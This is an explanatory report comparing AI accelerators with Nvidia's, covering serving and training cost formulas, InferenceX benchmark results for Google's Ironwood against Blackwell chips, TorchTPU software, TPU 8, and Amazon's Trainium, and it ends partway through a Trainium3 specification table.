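# Alternatives to Nvidia: can other AI chips run leading models at competitive cost, and are states building compute they can use?

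## What it takes to replace one AI chip with another

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to do the many multiplications and additions in an AI model in parallel. Companies use accelerators to train and run models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Inference, or serving, runs the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the accelerators used for this, and programmers control them through CUDA, Nvidia's own software. Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China design rival chips. Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have announced their own computing projects, partly to avoid depending on a few foreign companies.

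A rival chip can replace an Nvidia chip only if it runs leading models (those at or near the best available capability) correctly, fast enough, and at a cost someone will pay. A chip's specified speed is a poor guide to whether it will meet any of these conditions.

### Inside the chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's parameters and send them to the logic dies through thousands of very short wires. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two logic dies, each about as large as manufacturing allows, to eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

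Memory matters because of how language models produce text. They process it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each request has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens, so its speed depends mostly on how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip must fetch parameters again, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for everything earlier in the conversation. Its speed in this stage therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

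When a chip decodes for a single user, memory speed limits it far more than arithmetic does, as a rough calculation shows. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts") for each token, or some 49 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the chip must fetch 24.5 gigabytes from memory for each token. Nvidia's B300 can fetch 8 terabytes a second, enough for about 330 tokens, while its peak four-bit arithmetic would be enough for nearly 140,000. A single user would leave the arithmetic units almost idle, so operators decode for many users in one batch and share each fetch among them.

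The same model fills about 800 gigabytes at four bits, and the Blackwell chip with the most memory holds only 288. Several chips must therefore share one model and exchange results at every layer, and slow links between them would cancel out the benefit of better memory. Engineers call the group of chips on the fastest links a scale-up domain. It has eight GPUs (Nvidia's accelerators, which descend from graphics processors) in an ordinary Nvidia server and 72 in the company's NVL72 rack. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips so that the two don't interfere with each other. This is called disaggregated serving, but it requires moving the KV cache across the network. Training depends even more on the links, since tens of thousands of chips work on one job and sit idle whenever data arrives late.

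A chip can therefore be weak for one purpose and respectable for another. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. Per dollar, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance but the same memory bandwidth.

### The software between the model and the chip

Developers usually write a model's code in a general framework such as PyTorch, with little reference to any particular chip. To serve the model, they load it into an inference engine such as vLLM, SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, which groups requests into batches and manages the KV cache. In a large installation, a router above the engines sends each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache. Below the engines, communication libraries move data between chips. The bottom layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of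 the model's computation on one kind of chip, and the compilers that turn them into machine instructions. Nvidia calls its software stack CUDA; AMD's is called ROCm, Huawei's CANN and Amazon's Neuron.

The upper layers of the software carry over fairly well from one chip to another, but the kernels do not. When a developer releases a model with a new kind of attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), somebody has to write and tune a kernel for that step on every chip that will run the model. Generic kernels may exist, but they can be slow enough to make a good chip perform poorly.

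Mistakes at this level can occur without an error message. *Optimizations for Agentic Workloads*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two faults in running MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, on some AMD chips. The first arose because two slightly different encodings of 8-bit numbers are both called FP8. vLLM read the cache in one encoding while the chip used the other, which altered the data before the kernels received it. The second was that the AMD version of the model's code lacked an interface for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, so the engine would not start with that feature on. Engineers fixed both faults. But saying that a model runs on a chip can mean that it loads, that its answers are right, or that it is fast, and all three have to be checked again for each new model.

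### Cost per token

A chip serves a leading model at competitive cost if it produces output of the same quality, at the same speed for each user, for no more money than the Nvidia system its buyer could have had instead. Neither the price of the chip nor its speed settles that alone. The usual measure combines them, in the form that SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* sets out:

cost per million tokens = hourly TCO × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

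Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the hourly cost of owning and running a chip. It combines the purchase price, spread over the chip's working life, with the costs of servers, networking, power, cooling and financing.

If a hypothetical chip A costs $3.00 an hour and processes 6,000 tokens a second, or 21.6 million an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.139. If chip B costs $1.50 an hour and processes 4,000 tokens a second, or 14.4 million an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.104. Chip B is cheaper per token because its hourly price is half of chip A's, while its speed is only a third lower. It would still be cheaper per token at any price under $2.00 an hour.

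Most of the room for such discounts lies in the vendor's profit. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, put electricity and data-centre rent together at less than 20% of TCO in the typical case. The largest part is the gross margin of the company that sells the chip: some vendors charge four times what the hardware costs them, others less than twice. A chip that yields 20% fewer tokens per megawatt therefore adds under 4% to TCO. (An operator who has run out of power rather than money will see it differently, and rank chips by tokens per megawatt.)

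A discount can make up for only so much lost speed, because the buyer still has to pay for power and housing. Suppose these account for $0.60 of chip A's hourly cost, and chip B needs the same. Even if B were free, it would have to process 1,200 tokens a second to match A's cost per token. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that for one model, at one high speed and with one serving program, Nvidia's chips would have been cheaper to use than AMD's even if AMD's had been free.

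The ranking also depends on interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Larger batches use the hardware more efficiently but make each user wait longer. Chen and colleagues compare a city bus with a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own but carry very different numbers of passengers. Suppose that at a fast 100 tokens a second per user, chip A produces 2,000 tokens a second in total and chip B only 800. A million tokens then cost $0.42 on A and $0.52 on B, reversing the earlier ranking. A cost figure therefore means very little unless it comes with the speed at which it was calculated.

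Number format also matters. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits per number doubles throughput at some risk to answer quality, but the chip needs circuits and kernels for the format. SemiAnalysis measured the model Kimi K2.5/K2.6 on Nvidia's B200 in two four-bit formats, INT4 and Nvidia's own NVFP4. NVFP4 cut the cost per million tokens by a factor of 2.45 to 2.74 relative to INT4. Someone comparing vendors without accounting for number format could easily mistake its effect for a difference between chips.

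Longer prompts also raise the cost of each output token, because their larger KV caches take up memory that could have served other users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how long the requests were. Output tokens cost far more to produce than cached input tokens do to process, so a cost per million of all tokens can be far lower than a cost per million output tokens.

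The price a customer pays differs from all of these costs. A provider has to charge more than its costs to stay in business, and it still pays for its chips when demand is low. If chip A is idle half the time, its real cost per million tokens doubles to $0.28. Competition or subsidies can also push prices down, so a low price is only weak evidence that the chip behind the service is cheap.

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes a chip's total cost of ownership (TCO) for the company that designed it from its TCO for an outside customer, who also pays the designer's margin. For Ironwood, a recent generation of Google's TPU accelerator, SemiAnalysis estimates an internal TCO of about $1.03 per chip-hour. In one preview test, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 at the external TCO and 77% more at the internal one, which implies an external TCO of roughly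 $1.21 per chip-hour. The internal figure describes Google's own costs, so anyone choosing what to buy or rent needs the external one, which is the only kind SemiAnalysis has for Nvidia's chips.

### The cost of training

The matching formula for training is:

training cost = total computation × hourly cost ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × MFU × (1 − share of time lost))

Total computation is very roughly six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Peak speed is the maximum number of operations the chip can perform per second. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. The last term covers hours lost to failures and restarts, which matter because one broken chip can halt a job running on thousands.

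Suppose a training run needs 10²⁵ operations. Chip A has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses 40% of that peak (its MFU), and loses 10% of its time to failures. At $3.00 an hour per chip, the run costs about $23 million. Chip B costs half as much per hour and has 80% of the peak speed, but its software is less mature, so its MFU is 25% and it loses 20% of its time to failures. The run costs about $26 million on chip B, even though chip B has 60% more peak speed per dollar. With 10,000 chips, the run also takes 72 days instead of 32, and for a company in a race the delay may matter more than the higher cost. Good results in serving don't show that a chip will do well in training, because a serving job can run on a few dozen chips and recover from a fault in moments.

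### How InferenceX measures chips

Much of the best public evidence on serving costs comes from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. For each combination of chip, model, number format and serving engine, a script starts a server on real hardware and a second program sends it requests. The script repeats the run with increasing numbers of simultaneous requests and different ways of dividing the model among chips. Each run measures tokens per second per chip and tokens per second per user, which is called interactivity. The results that no other result beats on both measures form a curve, which can be converted into a cost curve using the chip's total cost of ownership (TCO). A fair comparison between two chips uses their costs at the same interactivity.

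The original tests use random text of set lengths. About 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out represents chat, 1,000 in and 8,000 out represents reasoning, and 8,000 in and 1,000 out represents summarising. In August 2026 Quilici and colleagues added AgentX, which replays 393 recorded sessions of AI coding agents. They replaced the words with synthetic tokens but kept the lengths, pauses, repeated passages and bursts of parallel sub-agents. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Nearly all of that input repeats what the system has already processed, so the result depends heavily on whether the software can find and reuse its cache. One change to AMD's own engine raised the share of input it reused from 5.6% to 96%.

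Anyone can trace a point on the charts to its public log and rerun the script, which most vendors' claims don't allow. But the tests use downloadable models as stand-ins for the closed ones of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the recorded sessions come from SemiAnalysis's own staff. Nvidia and AMD supply hardware and help to tune the settings. An engine can also stream quickly after a long wait for the first token, so that delay needs checking too. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but not Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, so most of the evidence for those two has to come from the vendors and their customers. Results also go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a dashboard from autumn 2026, shows many costs that differ from those of one or two months earlier on the same hardware. Most of the listed changes are decreases,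 but at least one is an increase.

SemiAnalysis estimates the hourly costs from its models of hardware and data-centre costs and from surveys of cloud companies and their customers. Chen and colleagues assumed a four-year working life for chips that an operator owns, and a three-year contract with a quarter paid up front for rented ones. A shorter working life would disadvantage the chip with the higher purchase price. SemiAnalysis writes in *Total cost of ownership* that TCO "remains a model and should be read with its assumptions". A 10% advantage in these estimates therefore probably means little, though a twofold advantage is harder to attribute to the assumptions alone.

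### Who has the chips, and where

Analysts use the H100-equivalent to add up different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3. The unit leaves out memory, links between chips and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

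By this measure, Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). They were about half of the roughly 20 million units shipped by the five largest designers. The market has grown a great deal since, but Nvidia seems likely to keep its majority for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Google's TPUs, the largest alternative, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, or about a third of Nvidia's expected quarterly average.

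Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a finding by Oxford researchers that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Some of what they own is abroad, so a data centre in one country may be owned and controlled by a company in another.

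### Independence from whom

A buyer who wants to be independent of Nvidia may have any of several goals. One is to have a second vendor. This can save a lot of money because Nvidia's margin is a large part of the total cost of ownership, and even a buyer who never switches can use the second vendor to negotiate a lower price from Nvidia.

Changing vendors does little to make a buyer independent of the suppliers that nearly all vendors share. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all leading-edge AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on the industry in late 2025, and a shortage of it, or a crisis in Taiwan, would affect buyers of Google's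 TPUs as well as buyers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain and has a severe shortage of memory as a result.

The remaining kind is legal. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its licensing rules have reached well beyond China and Nvidia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim cited G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which needed a US licence to import chips from Cerebras, a small American rival of Nvidia. A government worried about Washington therefore gains very little by switching from one American designer to another.

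### From announcement to use

Government projects need one more yardstick, since an announced data centre cannot answer anyone's requests. A project can stand at any of these stages:

- Announced: a government or company has named a site, a budget or a number of chips.
- Financed: investors or a treasury have committed the money, as opposed to expressing interest.
- Chips delivered: the hardware has arrived, with any export licence it needed.
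- Powered: the chips have electricity and cooling. A current chip draws around 1,000 watts and the whole site about twice the total for its chips, so 100,000 of them need some 200 megawatts.
- Open to users: the researchers, companies or agencies the project is meant for can get time on the machines, with software that works.
- Running leading models: somebody trains or serves a model there that is near the best available.

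Even experienced buyers need time to get delivered chips running. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million were operating, assuming installation takes three months. A country building its first large site should probably expect longer. Only chips that have reached the fifth stage count as usable capacity. Large projects tend to be at several stages at once, with a first hall open, a second waiting for its grid connection and the rest only announced, so a headline figure in megawatts or chips has to be broken down by stage before it can be compared with other figures.

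## Google's TPU

Google has designed its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for more than a decade. The first ones handled internal jobs such as voice recognition and translation (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). Google now uses TPUs to train and run Gemini, its family of leading models, and rents and sells the chips to other companies. The two most recent generations are Ironwood (TPUv7) and TPU 8, which Google announced in April 2026.

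### How a TPU differs from a GPU

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in matrix units, which are square grids of cells. Each cell multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid and keeps it there while the data for many tokens streams in from one edge. Partial sums pass directly from cell to cell without being written to memory, and the finished results leave at the far side. Ironwood's grids are 256 by 256 cells, so each grid can do 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, four times as many as the 128-by-128 grids of TPU v5.

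Nvidia's GPUs do the same multiplications in much smaller blocks, so they handle models with unusual dimensions better. If a matrix is narrower than the TPU's grid, the compiler fills the gap with zeros, and the cells that multiply them do no useful work. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its attention step uses vectors 128 numbers long, which fill half the width of Ironwood's grid, so the main calculations in that step can use at most 50% of the grid. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses vectors of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. Nvidia's B200 loses almost nothing on either model. A developer who designs a model for TPUs can choose dimensions that fit, but anyone running a model designed on GPUs has to accept the loss or write special kernels.

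A TPU also relies more on its compiler than a GPU does. Circuits in a GPU schedule many operations while a program runs. Google's compiler, XLA, sets most of a TPU's schedule beforehand by turning the graph of a model's operations into a program for data of known dimensions. This suits regular work, but the number of active requests changes constantly when a model is serving users, so engineers compile programs for several batch sizes and pad each batch up to the next size. The padding can reduce throughput. In one test with 64 simultaneous requests, throughput rose from 2,328 to 2,516 tokens per second per chip when engineers sized some of the bookkeeping for the requests in progress instead of for the maximum.

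Google's fast network links far more chips than Nvidia's. Each Ironwood chip connects to six neighbours, two along each of three dimensions, and the ends of every row are joined to form a loop, an arrangement called a torus. Sixty-four chips form a cube that fills one rack, and optical switches, which steer light with mirrors, link the cubes into a superpod of up to 9,216 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. The disadvantage of a torus is that data may need several hops to reach a distant chip, whereas Nvidia's switches connect any two chips in a rack in a single hop. But a training job can spread over thousands of TPUs without leaving the fast network, and when a chip or a link fails, the optical switches can route around it in seconds.

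### Leading models trained on TPUs

Gemini is probably the best evidence that a company can build a leading model without depending on Nvidia. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says TPUs are used to train and serve Gemini, and Ibarra and colleagues write that every generation of Gemini runs on them. In *TPUv7* (November 2025), Patel, Xie and Nishball called Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus the two best models in the world and reported that TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips made up most of the infrastructure for training and serving them. The rest may include some Nvidia chips, particularly at Anthropic, which uses several kinds of chip.

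Google had unusual advantages, though. It designs the chip, the compiler, the network and the model, and its engineers have had years to fit each to the others. Gemini therefore shows the hardware is good enough, but it is weaker evidence that another company could do the same.

Anthropic's orders are better evidence on that point. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying over 400,000 and renting over 600,000 through Google Cloud. It uses TPUs mainly for training, with some inference. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to overtake Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, as the largest user of TPUs by 2029. If all million chips were Ironwoods, they would amount to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 2 million that Epoch AI gives for Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The commitment doesn't show that a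 million chips are already working. Still, Anthropic can buy from Nvidia and has chosen to spend a great deal on TPUs, which suggests that it finds their cost competitive for training.

Direct figures on training costs are much scarcer. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports some results that Google gave in October 2026 for TorchTPU, its new software for running PyTorch on TPUs. Google tried the training software on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips and reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of up to 52% with Qwen3-8B. That is a good share of the chip's peak, but Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters. A large mixture-of-experts model must send far more data between chips, so its MFU may well be lower.

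### Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell chips

The evidence on serving is much better. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside test of Ironwood on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open benchmark, comparing it with two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and the B300. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, in FP8, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. They used the same chips for both prefill and decode, and did not use speculative decoding on either company's chips.

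The first four rows of this table give the measurements and the published costs. The last three follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
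| Average wait for the first token with 256 simultaneous requests | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Implied hourly cost of a chip | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Implied cost per million tokens at 20 tokens a second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Implied tokens per second per chip at 100 tokens a second per user | 1,900 | 2,200 | 2,300 |

At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood was about 5% faster than either Nvidia chip and delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, it was slower than both, by around 14% compared with the B200, but it cost less per hour, so a million tokens were still 19% cheaper than on the B200 and 34% cheaper than on the B300. These costs count input and output tokens together, and eight of every nine tokens were input.

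The hourly costs come from two versions of the same comparison. At Google's internal cost, which SemiAnalysis puts at $1.03 an hour, the chip's lead over the B200 at the slower speed is 76.7%, while at the cost to an outside buyer it is 50.4%. Only the hourly cost changes between the two, so the buyer's cost must be higher by a factor of 1.767 ÷ 1.504, or 1.175:

$1.03 × 1.175 = $1.21

The B200's hourly cost follows from its speed. Ironwood processed 1.052 times as many tokens and delivered 1.504 times as many per dollar, so the B200 must cost 1.504 ÷ 1.052 times as much per hour:

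$1.21 × 1.504 ÷ 1.052 = $1.73

An outside buyer thus pays about 17% more for an Ironwood than Google does, all costs included. Google has some room to cut its price if it wants more customers, and so does Nvidia. The B200 would match Ironwood at 100 tokens a second per user if its hourly cost fell by 18%, to $1.41. At 20 tokens a second, the cost would have to fall by a third, to $1.15.

### How far the result carries

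Ironwood's lead over the B200 depends on modelled costs, and is small or absent in some settings. If an Ironwood cost its buyer $1.48 an hour instead of $1.21, its advantage at 100 tokens a second would disappear. At a median response time of 20 seconds the advantage is only 8%, well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and at around 30 seconds the B200 is cheaper. The 50% lead occurs only in one slow, heavily loaded setting, where users also waited 1.7 seconds longer for their first token than on the B200. That delay matters little for a 1,000-token answer that takes 50 seconds to arrive, but people notice it in a conversation.

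The choice of model probably favoured Google, because engineers from Google and its partners spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for Qwen3.5. Ibarra and colleagues write that it makes sense for Google to begin with models whose dimensions suit the chip, because awkward ones need new kernels before they can match a GPU. The gains from tuning suggest how much an untuned model might lose. Sorting tokens for the model's experts on Ironwood's SparseCores, small units that specialise in moving irregular data, raised throughput by 12% over the first version of the same idea. Storing part of the model's working state more compactly freed 76 gigabytes of memory and raised throughput by 18% in a test with long outputs. With Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, changing the block size in the attention kernel raised decode speed by 49%. Nvidia's chips have had years of such tuning on many more models, so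 an operator who picks a model at random should expect a worse result from Ironwood than the table shows.

Both sides also ran without some of their best features, which helped Google because Nvidia's chips have circuits for FP4 and Ironwood does not. An operator who accepts some risk to quality can use FP4 to serve the model more cheaply on Nvidia's chips than on Ironwood.

Another gap is disaggregated serving, which Google had used for Gemini for years but had not finished building for customers. Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood without disaggregation to Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 with it. Ironwood was competitive at short and long response times, but the Nvidia rack delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar at response times in between. SemiAnalysis used Google's internal cost for this comparison. At the outside buyer's $1.21, Nvidia's lead would grow to roughly 50%. A company that can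 buy a whole NVL72 rack and run it well would therefore do better with Nvidia for many uses, at least with the software available in September 2026.

The test used random text, so it did not measure the effect of cache reuse, on which the costs of coding agents depend. Reuse is harder than usual with Qwen3.5 because some of its layers replace the growing KV cache with a compact state that each new token overwrites, and the software must save copies of that state to resume from an earlier point. Google had built this feature by September, but the published costs do not reflect it. Ibarra and colleagues planned further tests with coding agents, disaggregated serving and the next TPU generation. They expected Ironwood to match or beat the GB300 once Google's software caught up. That is plausible given how quickly the software had improved, but the forecast comes from analysts who are openly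 enthusiastic about the chip.

### From JAX to TorchTPU

For most companies, software has been the main obstacle to using TPUs. Google developed the chips alongside its own frameworks, TensorFlow and later JAX, but most developers elsewhere write their models in PyTorch. Google's first software for running PyTorch on TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, appeared in 2020. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, whereas PyTorch/XLA collected operations into a graph and compiled them later. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), developers had to alter their code to mark the parts for compilation, compiling took a long time, and support for PyTorch's newer methods of spreading a model over many chips lagged behind.

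The next attempt kept PyTorch as the interface but ran JAX underneath. When a model in the serving engine vLLM called a PyTorch operation, a layer called TorchAX intercepted the call and translated it into one or more JAX operations, which XLA then compiled. This let Google reuse its mature JAX code. But vLLM could no longer use its own method of compiling models, and it had to pass the KV cache in a form that JAX could trace. SGLang, the other major open engine, maintained a separate version written for JAX. Every new feature in either engine required extra work to support TPUs.

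TorchTPU, which Google began in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team, removes the translation. PyTorch now treats a TPU as a native device, as it does an Nvidia GPU. This native support covers basic data structures, immediate execution of single operations, PyTorch's standard command for compiling a model, and its usual tools for dividing work among chips. It does not cover kernels, so the demanding steps still run on ones that engineers write for TPUs, usually in a language called Pallas. XLA is still the compiler. The engines can therefore share most of their scheduling and batching code between GPUs and TPUs.

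Google released TorchTPU on schedule. According to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026), the company introduced the project on 7 April and promised public code within the year. The software was in private testing in early September, with a release due around the PyTorch Conference in mid-October, and Google published the code on 20 October. Simpson writes that some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it for training and inference.

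According to the same announcement, the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, run on TPUs without modification. In the simplest case, a developer changes one word in the code, from "cuda" to "tpu". This makes the hardware much easier to try, but it is weaker evidence about cost, because the list includes many small and old models, and Simpson says a one-word change will not produce peak speed when a model's dimensions suit a GPU. Google's next targets for tuning were Kimi K3 and GLM5.3, two large open models from China. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model that fits the matrix units takes weeks to prepare, and that one that does not fit needs new kernels first. They expect the engines will soon support new models on TPUs at or near release. In September 2026, the engines' developers still focused that early support on Nvidia's chips, with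 AMD's some way behind.

### TPU 8

Google split the eighth generation of its TPU into two designs. TPU 8t is for training and keeps the torus network. TPU 8i is for inference and adds circuits for FP4, which Ironwood lacked. It also has a new network, Boardfly, in which switches connect chips in a flatter hierarchy. Data can travel between any two of roughly a thousand chips in at most about 7 hops, down from 16 in a torus of similar size. This should benefit mixture-of-experts models, because every layer sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and must wait for the last result to arrive. TPU 8i also has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as before, so it can keep more of the KV cache close to the arithmetic units.

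The performance figures for the new chips come from Google and use Ironwood as the baseline. Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer* reports an 80% gain in inference performance per dollar for TPU 8i. If that gain applied to the test above, the cost at 100 tokens a second would fall from $0.181 to about $0.10 per million tokens, but a vendor's best case seldom applies at every speed. Reports differ on what Google claims for TPU 8t. Rijo (2026), in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*, reports up to 2.7 times better training performance, while Converge Digest's *Google unveils 8th gen TPUs AI Hypercomputer with million scale clusters* gives the same number as a gain in performance for the price. The difference matters to buyers because a faster chip may also cost more.

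Google says a TPU 8t superpod has three times the processing power of an Ironwood superpod, but this appears to compare a four-bit figure with an eight-bit one. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* puts the new 9,600-chip pod at 121 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) in FP4, a four-bit format. The Ironwood pod reaches 42.5 exaflops in FP8, an eight-bit format, which makes the ratio 2.8. Developers who can train in FP4 would get the full gain. For others it would be closer to 1.4 times, by the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed.

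For training, the number of chips that can be connected may matter more than the speed of each chip. Tom's Hardware notes that a single Nvidia GPU is faster than a single TPU 8t, but that Nvidia's fastest links join at most 576 accelerators. Google says it can connect 134,000 of its chips within one data centre and over a million across several sites.

Nvidia also has a newer generation, called Vera Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues expect TPU 8i to be competitive with the 72-chip Rubin rack, though they made that judgement before testing the chip. Google is hedging by offering customers both, and Google Cloud announced Rubin systems for rent together with TPU 8.

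### Who can buy or rent them

Until recently, customers could only rent TPUs from Google Cloud. Ironwood is the first generation that Google also sells outright, to compete for other companies' inference work, and some customers now install TPUs in their own data centres. Meta is one of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities, which is a real but narrow market for a chip with a claim to be the main alternative to Nvidia's.

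The terms depend heavily on the customer's size. The $1.21 an hour in the September test is an estimate of what it costs a very large laboratory to own the chips. A smaller company that rents from Google Cloud pays a cloud price, so it can't assume it will get the 50% advantage, or any advantage. Renting also leaves Google in control of the hardware, and Google needs the same chips for Gemini, which competes with the models of some of its biggest TPU customers. Buying chips reduces dependence on Google, but it requires a data centre, people who can run TPUs, and an order large enough to interest Google.

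Google announced two further versions on 9 November 2026 without prices or a list of regions, Rijo reports. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t and keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, for customers in regulated industries. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package to serve models with very long contexts. Citing Bloomberg, *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) reports a 2027 launch.

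## Amazon's Trainium and other in-house chips

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company, rents out both Nvidia's GPUs and Trainium, an accelerator designed by Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs. Most of Trainium's use comes from an outside customer, Anthropic, whereas Google developed the TPU for its own models. Trainium is therefore a better test than the TPU of whether a company can build a leading model on a chip it does not make.

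### Cheap memory bandwidth

Trainium2, which AWS installed in very large numbers in 2025, is much weaker than Nvidia's chips of the same period. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives it a peak of 667 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 2,500 trillion, or about 3.7 times as many, for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. Trainium2 has 2.9 terabytes a second and the Nvidia GPU has 8, or 2.8 times as much.

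Trainium2 is designed to have more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than a GB200 has. Its arithmetic is cheaper than a GB200's only if the chip costs less than 27% as much per hour, but its memory bandwidth is cheaper at anything under 36%. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Nvidia is well ahead on the cost of training arithmetic and that Trainium2 is ahead on the cost of bandwidth.

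Bandwidth limits decoding, so it also matters for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily late in training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary decoding and can take up much of the computing time. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic pursued reinforcement learning more aggressively than other laboratories and was heavily involved in designing Trainium.

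Amazon keeps the chip cheap mainly by leaving little profit for its design partners and suppliers. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Amazon bargains hard with its design partners, buys the same part from several suppliers, and cools most of its chips with air. Air cooling limits how densely Amazon can pack the chips, but it can install them in buildings almost identical to those it designed in 2021, while competitors wait for sites with liquid cooling.

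### Trainium3 and the 144-chip UltraServer

AWS released Trainium3 in December 2025. The figures below come from Amazon and SemiAnalysis, some of them by simple arithmetic.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 667 trillion | 667 trillion |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | about 1,250 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
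| Link speed to nearby chips, each way | 0.6 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Largest scale-up domain | 64 chips | 144 chips |

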